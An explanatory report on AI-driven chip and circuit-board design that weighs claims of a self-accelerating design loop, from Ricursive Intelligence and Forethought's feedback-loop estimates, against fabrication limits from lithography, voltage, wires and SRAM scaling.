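# Is AI-driven design of chips and circuit boards accelerating, or does fabrication technology limit it?

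## How chips and circuit boards are designed and made

A computer chip is a piece of silicon that can hold many billions of transistors. A circuit board is a plate that connects chips to each other and to the rest of a device. Engineers design, lay out and check both with electronic design automation (EDA) software. They did most of this work by hand until the mid-1970s. Software then took over one step after another as chips grew, and the latest addition to that software is machine learning.

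To judge whether AI-driven design is accelerating, we need to know how fast AI improves designs, compared with what engineers and conventional software already achieve, and what limits that improvement. Even a perfect designer could use only the transistors and wires that a factory can make. Both the speed and the limits depend on how a chip is designed and made.

### From specification to logic gates

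A chip design starts as documents and slides that set out what the chip must do and how fast. Engineers then divide the chip into modules, decide how data moves between them, and often write a model in C++ or MATLAB as a reference for later checks (Xu, Li and Schlichtmann, 2026, *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design*). Nobody can count the options at this stage, and there is no formula for scoring them, so experienced engineers mostly judge them by comparison with earlier chips.

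Engineers next write register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in Verilog or SystemVerilog, which describes what the chip's logic does in each clock cycle. They check it with a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulation of the design and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The result is a pass or a fail, plus a measure of how much of the design's behaviour the tests exercised. Engineers can't test every possible input, because even a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 of them.

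Synthesis software then turns the RTL into logic gates. It first rewrites the code in a generic form, such as a network of AND gates and inverters, and shortens the longest chains of logic. Next, as *AutoEDA* (2025) explains, it maps the network onto standard cells, small ready-made circuits from the foundry (the company that runs the factory). The output is a netlist, a list of cells and the connections between them. An equivalence check compares the netlist before and after optimisation, and a netlist that fails should not move to the next step.

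### Power, performance and area

Engineers judge the result by its power, performance and area (PPA). Performance at this level mostly means delay, the time a signal takes to travel through the slowest path, because that path limits the clock speed.

Adders show how the three quantities trade off against each other. A ripple-carry adder works like a person adding on paper, going from right to left and carrying as it goes. It is the smallest kind of adder, but it is slow because the last bit can't be calculated until every earlier carry is known. Faster adders use extra gates to work out several carries at once. In *Cross-layer Optimization for High Speed Adders*, Ma, Roy and colleagues (2018) put two well-known fast designs for 64-bit numbers through synthesis and layout with an academic 32 nm cell library. The Kogge-Stone adder had a delay of 347.9 picoseconds and an area of 2,564 square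 micrometres, compared with 356.1 picoseconds and 1,793 square micrometres for the Sklansky adder. Kogge-Stone was about 2% faster but took up 43% more area and used 44% more energy per addition.

Neither adder is simply better. Engineers call a design Pareto-optimal if no other design improves one of the quantities without making another worse, and the set of all such designs is the Pareto frontier. A search program often needs a single number, though, so somebody has to weigh the quantities against each other. *CircuitVAE* (2024), a system that searches for adder designs, uses

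score = ω × delay + (1 − ω) × area,

where lower is better and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. A phone chip and a server chip might reasonably call for different weights.

Even one adder has an enormous number of possible designs. *PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) represents a 32-bit adder as a grid with 465 positions, each of which either holds a step of the carry calculation or is empty. That gives at most 2^465 designs, or about 10^140, although many of those combinations are not legal circuits.

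### From netlist to layout

Physical design gives every cell and wire a place on the silicon. The job varies greatly in size. The test circuits for layout software in *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) range from an elevator controller with 176 cells to an AI accelerator with 1.48 million.

Chip layout begins with a floorplan, which sets the chip's outline, the regions for its main parts and the positions of its pins. Engineers also plan the grid of wires that supplies power. The grid must deliver enough voltage to every part of the chip without taking up too much of the space needed for signal wires.

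Macro placement comes next. The software or the engineer positions the macros, which are large blocks, mostly memories, before the standard cells go in around them. *RollPlace* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that test circuits for this task usually have hundreds of macros. Industrial chips have more. With only 100 macros and a grid of 100 by 100 positions, each macro has 10,000 possible positions, and together they have 10^400 arrangements, including those in which blocks overlap.

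Scoring an arrangement properly would mean finishing the whole layout, because the true length of the wires is known only after routing. Placement programs therefore use an estimate, the half-perimeter wirelength. For each net, meaning a group of pins that must connect, they draw the smallest rectangle that contains all the pins and add its width to its height:

HPWL = Σ over all nets of [(max x − min x) + (max y − min y)].

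Half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) takes very little time to compute and tracks the routed length fairly well. But it doesn't measure timing or power, and a layout with a low HPWL can still be poor.

Standard cells are too numerous to place one by one, so conventional software treats their positions as continuous variables and minimises a smooth function of them, then shifts the cells into legal rows. It then builds the clock tree, which delivers the clock signal to all storage elements at nearly the same moment. Routing follows in two steps, as *Physical Design* (2024) describes. The software first makes a rough global plan of which wires go through which regions, then a detailed plan that assigns every piece of wire to a metal layer.

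Signals in the finished layout must arrive on time. For each path, software calculates the slack, which is the time available minus the time the signal takes. If any path has negative slack, the chip will not run reliably at the intended speed. Li and colleagues score a complete layout by its worst slack, total cell area, the share of the core that the cells fill and the number of design-rule violations. Because the steps depend on one another, a poor floorplan may show up only as congested wiring several steps later, and engineers then have to go back and rerun much of the flow.

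Final checks compare the layout with the netlist and with the foundry's rules. The design team then sends the finished layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry makes a set of masks from the layout and builds the chip layer by layer, using light to print each pattern (lithography). The resolution of lithography limits how small the features can be. A serious fault found after tape-out usually means new masks and another pass through the foundry, so checking takes up much of the effort before tape-out.

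### How the factory's limits enter the software

Designers work from a process design kit (PDK), a set of files that the foundry releases for each process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. (A node's name, such as 7 nm, no longer matches any measured dimension.) *Understanding the PDK Generation Process* (Shaji, 2026) lists three main kinds of content in a PDK: the electrical properties of the wires, the timing and power of the cells, and the design rules.

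The design rules set minimum widths, minimum gaps, and a margin of metal around each connection between layers, because lithography cannot print a line below a certain width and the machines can align one layer with the next only to a certain precision. For SKY130, an open PDK for a process run by the foundry SkyWater, the *Summary of Key Periphery Rules* gives 140 nm as both the minimum width and the minimum gap for wires on the first metal layer, so parallel wires repeat every 280 nm at best. In ASAP7, a 7 nm kit for research, they repeat every 36 nm, so nearly eight times as many fit side by side. However, ASAP7 is an academic model, and SiliconCompiler's *Pre-Defined PDKs* warns that no factory can manufacture designs made with it, which matters when interpreting research results that use it.

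The timing files similarly hold a table of delays and energies for each cell, which vary with how sharply the input signal changes and how much wiring the cell has to drive. Timing software adds up these delays along each path. Any score that an AI method improves therefore depends on figures from the foundry. A better layout can shorten wires, avoid congestion or use more suitable cells, but it cannot make a given cell faster than its table allows or pack wires more tightly than the rules permit. A new process changes the tables and the rules, and therefore the best design possible.

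### Circuit boards

Board design follows the same pattern with fewer and larger parts. An engineer draws a schematic, which shows the components and their connections, and chooses most of the components from manufacturers' catalogues. The next step is placing the components on the board. Connectors must line up with openings in the case, hot parts need airflow, and some components have to sit within millimetres of the chip they support. Routing then connects the pins with copper tracks on one or more layers, and plated holes connect tracks on different layers.

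A board design must make every connection and follow every design rule. Engineers also consider the board's size, heat, electrical signal quality and number of layers, since more layers cost more. The board manufacturer sets its own design rules, with minimum track widths commonly around a tenth of a millimetre, thousands of times wider than the finest wires on a chip. The factory etches the copper layers, presses them together, and drills and plates the holes. Machines then place the components on solder paste, and an oven melts the solder. Making and assembling a board is much cheaper and faster than making a chip, so a board team can build a prototype, test it and correct it, whereas a chip team has to rely on simulation.

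### How AI methods search for designs

Three families of AI method appear throughout this field, and many systems combine them.

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and reward. Roy and colleagues, at Nvidia, start from a simple adder and let the program add or delete one step of the carry calculation at a time. After each change, synthesis software builds the new circuit, and the reward is the reduction in area and delay. A neural network gets better at predicting which changes will help, including those whose benefit appears only a few moves later. For 64-bit adders, the training took about 500,000 changes and five days on a cluster. The best-known use of reinforcement learning for macro placement is Google's AlphaChip, which places blocks one at a time and receives its reward when the layout is complete. An early mistake restricts every later move, whereas a human designer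 can go back and shift any block at any time. Zhou and colleagues try to fix this weakness with a second round of search. Commercial tools may use reinforcement learning more indirectly. Synopsys, an EDA company, launched DSO.ai in March 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*. DSO.ai adjusts the settings of conventional layout software instead of drawing the layout itself.

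Evolutionary search needs no training. A program makes random changes to a set of designs, scores the variants, keeps the best and repeats. Simulated annealing, a related method, changes a single design and sometimes accepts a worse version early on to avoid getting stuck. Both methods can use any score that a computer can calculate, but they must score a great many designs. On the machine that Ma and colleagues used, one adder took about 5.5 minutes to go through synthesis and layout, so 10,000 variants would take 38 days. A quick estimate can replace the full run, but it can mislead. When Roy and colleagues trained their program on a simple formula for area and delay, its adders beat the textbook designs by that formula, but after real synthesis the Sklansky adder from 1960 could reach a lower delay in less area than the program's adders.

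Language-model agents work more like human engineers. They read a specification or an error log, write RTL code or a script for the EDA tools, run the tools, and revise their work based on the results. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts 115 such systems, and some commercial ones also cover circuit boards. In most of them, conventional software still does the placing, routing and checking. Performance depends heavily on the system around the model. On a benchmark of layout tasks by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 18.9% alone and 84.4% inside a system that gave it separate planning and debugging agents and written guidance from experienced engineers. Failures are typically subtle. Xu and colleagues point out that generated code may compile and pass basic tests but still contain timing errors or mishandle rare cases, and such errors get harder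 to trace with each later step.

### Better than what?

Claims that AI designs "better than humans" depend on the baseline, the result the AI has to beat. An engineer's first draft is a weak baseline because the engineer expects to revise it many times. An expert's final layout, after weeks of revision, is much harder to beat. The best conventional software may be harder still, and it keeps improving, partly because it now runs on the same graphics processors as the AI.

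Ma and colleagues used machine learning to pick promising adder designs from a very large set, and their results show how much the choice of design matters. The table gives the differences, calculated from their measurements, between their adders and four baselines.

| Baseline | Delay | Area | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kogge-Stone (textbook design, 1973) | −2.6% | −14.9% | −21.1% |
| DesignWare (commercial library) | −2.2% | −13.8% | −15.1% |
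| Sklansky (textbook design, 1960) | −0.9% | −2.2% | −3.3% |
| Earlier synthesis algorithm (2015) | −1.6% | −3.0% | −8.5% |

The size of the improvement depends on which human design is the baseline. The new adders used 15% less area than one famous design, but the gain over another was 2%. The comparison also slightly favours the method, because for each baseline the researchers chose one of their own adders that beat it on all three measures. The textbook adders are not quite the best that people can design. Their inventors favoured regular patterns partly because people had to draw the layouts by hand, a constraint that disappeared long ago.

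The savings Roy and colleagues report also varied within a single experiment. Their 32-bit adders needed up to 16% less area than earlier designs at the tightest timing, but only 2 to 8% less over much of the range. They also tested their adders with a commercial tool and an industrial 8 nm cell library, a harder test than the open-source tools they had used in training. In that test, their adders beat the commercial tool's own at every delay target except the fastest, which would matter most to a designer who needs speed.

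## The case that AI-driven design is accelerating

People who think AI-driven design is accelerating point to a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips, those chips train better AI, and that AI designs still better chips. A single improvement, such as an adder that takes up a few percent less area, doesn't change the pace of computing. The start-up Ricursive Intelligence is trying to build this loop, and the research organisation Forethought has tried to estimate whether such a loop would speed up or fade.

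### The founders' argument

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who created AlphaChip with colleagues at Google, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025. Goldie said in the company's launch announcement that "the multi-year chip design process is holding back the field" (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025).

Most of the figures for design time and cost come from Ricursive Intelligence's investors. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts design time at 12 to 24 months for older process nodes and 18 to 36 months for 5 nm or 3 nm. It puts the average cost at $200–250 million for 7 nm and $600–650 million for 3 nm, with human labour making up 50 to 70%. Lightspeed's *Investing in Ricursive Intelligence* (2026) gives two to three years and hundreds of millions of dollars for the fastest chips. Both firms profit if design is the bottleneck, so their figures are best read as rough.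 On Sequoia's numbers, a tool that removed all the labour would still leave a 3 nm design costing about $180 million to $325 million.

The founders care more about the delay than the cost. In *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, a podcast episode from the investor Sequoia Capital, Mirhoseini argues that AI methods now change faster than engineers can develop new chips, so they can't develop a model and a chip together. Goldie gives the example of graphics processors, which engineers designed to draw images. AI companies adopted them because they happen to be good at multiplying large matrices. If a new chip took weeks to develop, its designers could fit it to the models that would run on it.

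The last step relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI models improve predictably as developers use more computation. A more efficient chip provides more computation for the same money, so developers can build a better model, which can help design the next chip. Mirhoseini calls this "the recursive self-improvement loop that we are going after", so she sees it as a goal that has not yet been reached.

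Mirhoseini says AI would be much faster because a learning system keeps what it learned from each layout and can practise on more layouts than any engineer could in a lifetime. The founders don't want to train on customers' private designs, so they plan to generate artificial ones. Goldie expects these to outnumber the designs customers could share by orders of magnitude. They intend to use language models for the steps that involve code and specialised models for problems such as placement.

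They also want to optimise several steps together. Google engineers divided each TPU (the company's own AI chip) into dozens of blocks, each assigned to one person or team. The founders said at a conference in October 2026 that Ricursive's system optimises the whole chip at once, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). This could matter because the best layout for one block may leave its neighbours with long wires.

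At the same event, Goldie said that if a chip took a week to design, companies could afford custom chips for uses that don't justify the expense today, such as spacecraft and augmented reality. She expects demand for computation to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years, and argues that more data centres alone can't meet it. The founders call their long-term aim "designless". Many chip companies, including Nvidia, are already "fabless", meaning they design chips and pay a foundry to make them. A designless company would order custom chips without employing chip designers either.

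### What Ricursive has shown

By January 2026, Ricursive had raised $335 million and was valued at $4 billion. That month, CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* concluded that the company's case rested largely on its founders' earlier work rather than on public benchmarks or products. That earlier work is substantial. The company's entry for DAC, the main conference on design automation, lists AlphaChip and best-paper awards from 2023, 2025 and 2026 among its team's research. Google has used AlphaChip on several generations of TPU, although other researchers dispute how much it helped.

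The founders' targets for the new company are much more ambitious than anything in that record. TBPN Digest's *Ricursive Intelligence raises $35M from Sequoia to use AI for chip design* (2025), a third-party summary of an interview with Goldie, gives the company's goal as a tenfold improvement in the total cost of owning and running AI hardware. On the Sequoia podcast, the founders promised a first product within a year. In October 2026, they described wavy layouts that their system had produced and said they would share details later.

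Ricursive Intelligence's most concrete release was a language model, in November 2026. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes it as a general-purpose version of the model that runs the company's chip-design platform. Ricursive reports that it scored 80.52 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of coding agents, while Reflection's Beam, a model nearly eight times its size, scored 80.1. The company puts the full development cost at $32 million. TrustList's *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the score or the cost.

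This is decent evidence that the company can build a strong model cheaply, but weak evidence about chip design, because Ricursive published no chip-design result with the model and named no customer or tape-out. The company presents Ripple as a first step towards "closing the loop between models and the hardware that fuels them", but so far its researchers have only fitted the model to the hardware, by shaping it to run well on existing Nvidia chips. They also report that their training recipe needs up to 16 times less computation than the published one they started from, for similar performance on code, but that gain came entirely from software.

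### Forethought's three loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the gains from software, chip technology and building more factories, and examines whether each kind of gain could produce more of itself. The table gives its estimates, which the paper calls very rough. "Room left" is how much each source of progress could increase the computation available to AI, or provide an equivalent gain through efficiency, before reaching physical limits.

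| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | ~50% | ~10^12 |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to make the chips | ~65% | ~10^6 |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, with robots | Years to build a factory | ~80% | ~10^5 with energy captured on Earth |

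The chip-technology loop is the one that concerns Ricursive, but Forethought's definition covers much more than design. It includes all the research at Nvidia, at the foundry TSMC and at ASML, which makes lithography machines. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design straight away, whereas an improvement to ASML's machines has no effect until ASML has built the new machines and a factory has installed them. Design is therefore the fastest part of the loop, which supports Goldie and Mirhoseini's choice to start there.

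However, Forethought expects AI companies to automate their own software research before anyone automates chip research. Much of the knowledge about chips passes from master to apprentice inside companies that don't build AI, so there is less data to train on. The tasks are also more varied, and many experiments require a laboratory, so testing an AI's ideas is slow. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a burst of software progress comes first, and chips contribute more slowly years later. In another, software advances so far that AI then shortens the delays in chipmaking as well.

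### When a loop speeds up

A feedback loop can slow down without ever stopping if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether the loop accelerates depends on a number usually called r, which is how many times the output doubles when cumulative research doubles. For chips, the output is computation per dollar. Forethought's condition for acceleration is that r is greater than 1.

To see why, suppose that AI does all the research and runs on the chips it helps to improve, with a fixed budget. The second doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the first, the third twice as much as the second, and so on. But each doubling also makes the chips 2^r times better, so 2^r times as much AI research gets done per year. Each doubling therefore takes

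2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

times as long as the one before. If r is exactly 1, the extra work and the extra research cancel out and progress continues at a steady rate.

The first doubling in the next table takes 12 months. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table assumes that better chips arrive only at the end of each doubling.

| Doubling of research | r = 0.5: time taken | r = 0.5: chips compared with the start | r = 2: time taken | r = 2: chips compared with the start |
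|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 1.4× | 12 months | 4× |
| Second | 17 months | 2× | 6 months | 16× |
| Third | 24 months | 2.8× | 3 months | 64× |
| Fourth | 34 months | 4× | 6 weeks | 256× |

With r = 0.5, it takes more than seven years to make chips four times better, and the next fourfold improvement takes far longer. Better chips do speed up the research in this case, but not enough to offset its growing difficulty. With r = 2, chips improve 256-fold in less than two years.

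No real industry could follow the r = 2 column for long. By the third doubling, the AI would have a new generation of technology ready after three months, while factories would still need many months to adopt the previous one and make enough chips for it to matter. Manufacturing would limit the pace of progress, whatever the value of r, unless AI also shortened the manufacturing delays, as Forethought thinks it would.

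Physical limits also cut the process short. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold in total if it approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. (Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further.) A hundredfold improvement is fewer than seven doublings, which chips would reach in the fourth row of the table if r = 2. This improvement is also far less than the 10,000-fold growth in demand that Goldie predicts, so most of that growth would have to come from more chips, better software or a new kind of hardware.

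### The evidence for r

Forethought's main evidence is that in past decades, each time the industry's total research on hardware doubled, computation per dollar doubled about five times, so r was about 5. This did not lead to runaway growth because companies had to hire and train researchers, and faster chips did not add any. Forethought argues that AI would remove this limit, since a better chip can run more AI researchers for the same money.

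Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at only 65%, even though an r of 5 is well above 1, because two corrections would lower r. Past research budgets paid for experiments and equipment as well as people's thinking, and AI would multiply mainly the thinking. Returns should also fall as chips get closer to physical limits. Forethought judges that r would probably stay above 1 after both corrections, but it gives no corrected figure. It is less confident about software, for which it cites a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It puts the chance that software and chip technology together would accelerate at about 75%.

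These odds assume that AI already does practically all the research, and they leave out regulation and conflict. As long as engineers still do much of the work, a better chip speeds up only the part that AI does, so the loop is weaker than r indicates.

A more serious difficulty here is that the historical figure covers design and fabrication together. If research on both grew at the same rate and their contributions add up, a loop based on design alone would accelerate only if design accounted for more than one of the five doublings, or over a fifth of the progress. The corrections for equipment and physical limits would raise that threshold. Forethought's evidence does not separate the two contributions, so it supports an accelerating chip industry better than it supports Ricursive's narrower claim about design.

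### Faster, better and compounding

Optimistic accounts often treat three separate claims as one. Within a few lines, Radical Ventures' *Ricursive Intelligence*, another investor's page, moves from development cycles that shrink "from years to weeks" to better chips, and then to "rapidly compounding performance gains". Development could speed up without producing better chips, and better chips might not lead to compounding gains.

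To show that AI shortens design, a company would need to compare whole projects of similar difficulty, from specification to tape-out, with and without AI, and include the time spent checking and correcting the AI's work. A speedup in one step is weak evidence that the whole project takes less time. Sequoia Capital credits AlphaChip with cutting floorplanning from months to hours, but Mirhoseini herself describes AlphaChip as covering one part of physical design. Manufacturing time also limits the gain from faster design. If a chip takes 24 months to design and 12 months to manufacture, designing it in a week makes the design step about a hundred times as fast but the whole cycle only about three times as fast.

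Testing whether AI makes designs better, rather than just faster to produce, requires comparing them with a strong baseline for the same function on the same process node. The measurements must also matter in the finished chip. Goldie recalls that when she and Mirhoseini first showed Google's chip engineers their improvements in half-perimeter wirelength, the engineers were "kind of angry". They wanted to see routed wirelength, congestion, timing violations, power and area. Faster design can lead to better design if a team uses the time saved to try more options, but the team may instead ship a chip of the same quality sooner.

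Compounding is the hardest to show because no single gain can establish it. If AI halves design time once and then stops improving, chips arrive sooner from then on, but the pace doesn't keep rising. Evidence for compounding would have to cover several generations of chips and show that better chips made the next round of design go faster or further.

The founders' best evidence is Goldie's statement that AlphaChip's lead over human layouts grew with each generation of TPU. She explains that AlphaChip had trained on more chip blocks by then, but this learning from practice could have happened on the old hardware. A direct test would be to train a design tool twice for the same money, once on the old chips and once on the new ones, and compare the resulting designs. Repeating this over several chip generations would give a first estimate of r for design alone.

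## The case that fabrication sets the limit

A chip can contain only what a factory can make, so every function has a best possible design on a given manufacturing process. Once a search comes close to that design, little improvement remains. On this view, AI might greatly improve designs for today's process, but only once, and chips would then improve only as fast as factories do.

Suppose the best possible design for a chip uses half the energy of the engineers' design, and an AI system finds it. TSMC expects A14, a process due in 2028, to use up to 30% less power than N2, which entered production in 2025, at the same speed. Two steps of that size, taking about six years, would also halve the energy (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so the AI system would have matched about six years of manufacturing progress at once. After that, energy use would fall only as fast as manufacturing improved, and the loop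 that Goldie and Mirhoseini describe would stop after one turn.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, on the blog amistrongeryet, makes a similar point from history. Chips have helped to design chips for decades, because EDA software needs a lot of computing power and runs faster on better chips. This did not lead to runaway progress, which the post attributes to the manufacturing process limiting what chips can do. The history is suggestive, but it also fits Forethought's explanation that faster chips did not add researchers.

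### What light can print

A lithography machine projects the pattern on a mask onto a silicon wafer at reduced size. The hardest pattern to print is a set of closely spaced parallel lines. Engineers describe it by its half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next. ASML gives the formula for the smallest feature a machine can print:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture.

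The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the angle of the light and the coating on the wafer, and has a physical minimum of 0.25. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm.

| Numerical aperture | Smallest half-pitch at k1 = 0.3 | At the physical limit, k1 = 0.25 |
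|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (standard EUV) | 12.3 nm | 10.2 nm |
| 0.55 (High NA) | 7.4 nm | 6.1 nm |
| 0.75 (possible successor) | 5.4 nm | 4.5 nm |

Reducing k1 from 0.3 to 0.25 makes features only 17% smaller. Larger gains need a higher numerical aperture or a shorter wavelength, both of which require new machines. The industry will need a numerical aperture above 0.75 by around the second half of the 2030s, according to Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV*.

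The formula applies to a single exposure. A factory can print finer patterns by splitting them across several exposures, but this takes longer and each exposure must line up with the others.

Besides lithography, the transistor's own parts also limit how small it can be. The gate has to be long enough to shut off the current, and the electrical contacts need room beside it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the distance between neighbouring transistor gates in a 3 nm process as 48 nm, although a standard EUV machine could print lines about 25 nm apart. In the industry roadmap the paper cites, that distance is projected to shrink only to 38 nm by 2037.

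### The cost of a wider aperture

Standard EUV optics shrink the mask pattern fourfold in both directions, but High NA optics shrink it eightfold in one of them. A mask of the usual size therefore covers only 26 × 16.5 mm of the wafer, half the standard 26 × 33 mm. This is awkward for AI chips, which are large. Nvidia's H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, which fits in the full field of 858 square millimetres but not in the half field of 429.

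A factory can expose the two halves of a large chip separately and join them, which engineers call stitching. Tom's Hardware's *Intel surpasses one million High-NA EUV wafers processed* (2026) reports that stitching cuts output from 175 to 125 wafers an hour. Designers also have to plan the layout around the seam, so the machine's limit adds a restriction on placement. Larger masks would restore the full field, and ASML (2026) and TSMC aim for a pilot line for them by 2031 and production by 2033.

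Each High NA machine costs as much as $350 million, according to TechRadar's *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers*. TSMC considers the technology too expensive and unnecessary for now, as Lapedus reports in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, and plans to start using it in production in 2030.

As of September 2026, Intel was the only company selling chips it had made with High NA machines. It uses them for certain layers of some of its Panther Lake processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel also qualified those layers on standard EUV machines, so these chips are no denser than the others. Intel has put more than a million wafers through its High NA machines, but that number includes tests and research (ASML, 2026), and neither company gives a figure for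 production alone.

Other companies are preparing to follow. ASML (2026) says Samsung plans to use High NA for future memory chips. Tom's Hardware, in *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, expects Intel's next process, 14A, to be the first to rely on it for the most critical layers, with trial production in 2027. The machines still need work. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* that they were available 84% of the time in July, against a year-end target of 90%. If TSMC, the world's largest foundry, keeps to its plan, it will start production with the technology six years after Intel set up the first commercial machine in 2024, and better design software cannot shorten that wait.

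### Voltage and heat

Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors brought more speed at no cost in heat. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. Suppose engineers reduce every dimension and the voltage to 0.7 of their former values. Each switch then takes 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34 times the energy. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area and each can switch 1.4 times as often, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same:

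0.34 × 2.04 × 1.43 ≈ 1.

This pattern is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. It ended when the voltage could no longer fall along with the size. If the voltage stays fixed, each switch takes 0.7 times the energy instead of 0.34, and the same step doubles the heat per square millimetre. Designers then have to limit the clock speed or leave parts of the chip idle.

The voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor needs 60 millivolts of change at its gate to cut the current tenfold, so a low supply voltage leaves too little range to switch it off. Ho and colleagues put today's supply at roughly 0.7 volts. The theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts, but at that level a transistor would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Estimates of the practical minimum range from about 0.2 to 0.5 volts. Going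 from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the switching energy.

Heat still affects how much of each new process's gains a designer can use. TSMC's A14 process offers either up to 15% more speed at the same power or up to 30% less power at the same speed. It also fits at least 20% more logic into the same area. A designer who chose the full speed gain and packed the logic that tightly would therefore have to remove about 20% more heat from each square millimetre.

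### Wires and memory

A narrower wire carries signals more slowly than a wider one of the same length. Signal delay depends on resistance times capacitance, and narrowing a wire raises its resistance while barely changing its capacitance. Ho and colleagues found that capacitance stayed at around 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry reports from 2007 to 2022. Better insulation between the wires could reduce it by a factor of four at most, and the materials are often too brittle for a factory to use. Improvements continue, however. Lammers reports that TSMC cut resistance and capacitance by up to 20% in the layers that link N2's transistors to the wiring above.

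Wires also use a lot of energy. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a calculation on 16-bit numbers takes about 150 femtojoules. Sending a single bit across the chip takes 600, and reading a single bit from the main memory outside the chip takes about 5,000. Fetching one 16-bit number from that memory therefore takes more energy than 500 calculations. A good design can reduce these transfers by keeping data close to where the chip needs it, but the wires and memories that the factory makes largely determine how much energy each transfer takes.

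Keeping data close requires memory on the chip, usually static random-access memory (SRAM), and SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reports that the cell in TSMC's N3E process takes up 0.021 square micrometres, the same as in the older N5. TSMC used a cell of the same size in its 2 nm process. The density of logic nearly doubled over the same three generations, by TSMC's figures.

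SRAM as a whole still got somewhat denser, from 32 megabits per square millimetre in N5 to 38.1 in N2. Lapedus explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that TSMC achieved the latest increase by shrinking the circuits around the cells. This was a design improvement on an unchanged cell, and such improvements can't continue for long. About 48 million of these cells would fill a square millimetre, so the cells already take up roughly 80% of the memory's area, and even a perfect layout could add only about a quarter more density.

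### What each new process brings

The table shows the gains TSMC reports for its main processes. The N5 figures come from WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm*, and the N3E figures come from TSMC. As with A14, a chip can have either the speed gain or the power reduction listed, not both in full.

| Process | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Logic density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
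| N7 | N16 | up to +30% | −55% | 3× |
| N5 | N7 | +15% | −30% | 1.84× |
| N3E | N5 | about +20% | more than −30% | about 1.6× |
| N2P | N3E | +18% | −36% | 1.2× |
| A16 | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | up to 1.1× (whole chip) |
| A14 | N2 | up to +15% | up to −30% | more than 1.2× |

Gains in density have clearly shrunk, even allowing for the 10 nm process skipped in the step from N16 to N7. TSMC (2026) says that A13, due in 2029, will save 6% of the area compared with A14. Gains in speed and power have held up much better. Apart from A16, an intermediate step, each process since N5 has cut power by about a third. But the steps now take longer. TSMC started producing 3 nm chips in 2022 and 2 nm chips in 2025, and plans to start A14 in 2028. Even the near-term dates are uncertain. VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) puts mass production of A16 in the last quarter of 2026, whereas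 Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* puts it in 2027.

Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, write that improvements in scaling, power and cost "have slowed to a crawl". TSMC's figures support this for density but not for power. These figures are the company's own claims. A whole chip also usually gains less than its logic does, because it contains memory and analogue circuits as well.

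### How much efficiency silicon has left

Ho and colleagues, who wrote their paper at the research organisation Epoch, tried to estimate the most efficient processor that today's kind of silicon technology (CMOS) could ever produce. They add up the energy that one operation needs for switching transistors and for charging wires:

energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

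They then give each quantity a range of values that it might take at the limit.

| Quantity | Range at the limit |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wires charged per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

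A simulation that draws values from these ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes roughly 16 times as much circuitry as multiplying 4-bit numbers, so the limit for 16-bit numbers is about 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency.

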